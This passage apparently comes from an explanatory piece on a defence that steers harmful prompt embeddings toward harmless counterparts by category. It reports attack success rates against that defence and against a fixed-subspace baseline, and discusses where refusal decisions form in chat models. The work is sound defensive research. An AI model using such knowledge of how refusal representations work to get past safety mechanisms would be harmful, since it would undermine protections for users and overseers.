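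The researchers' own method checks which unsafe categories a prompt resembles and moves the prompt's vectors towards harmless counterparts in those categories only, instead of using a fixed subspace. In a small test with three samples of 30 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time with this method and 45.6% with a fixed subspace.

These results concern word meanings in an encoder that does not decide whether to refuse requests. A chat model can combine many such signals into one decision, so a subspace taken from the later layers where that decision forms could be smaller and more selective. It would still reflect any mistakes the model makes in distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones.
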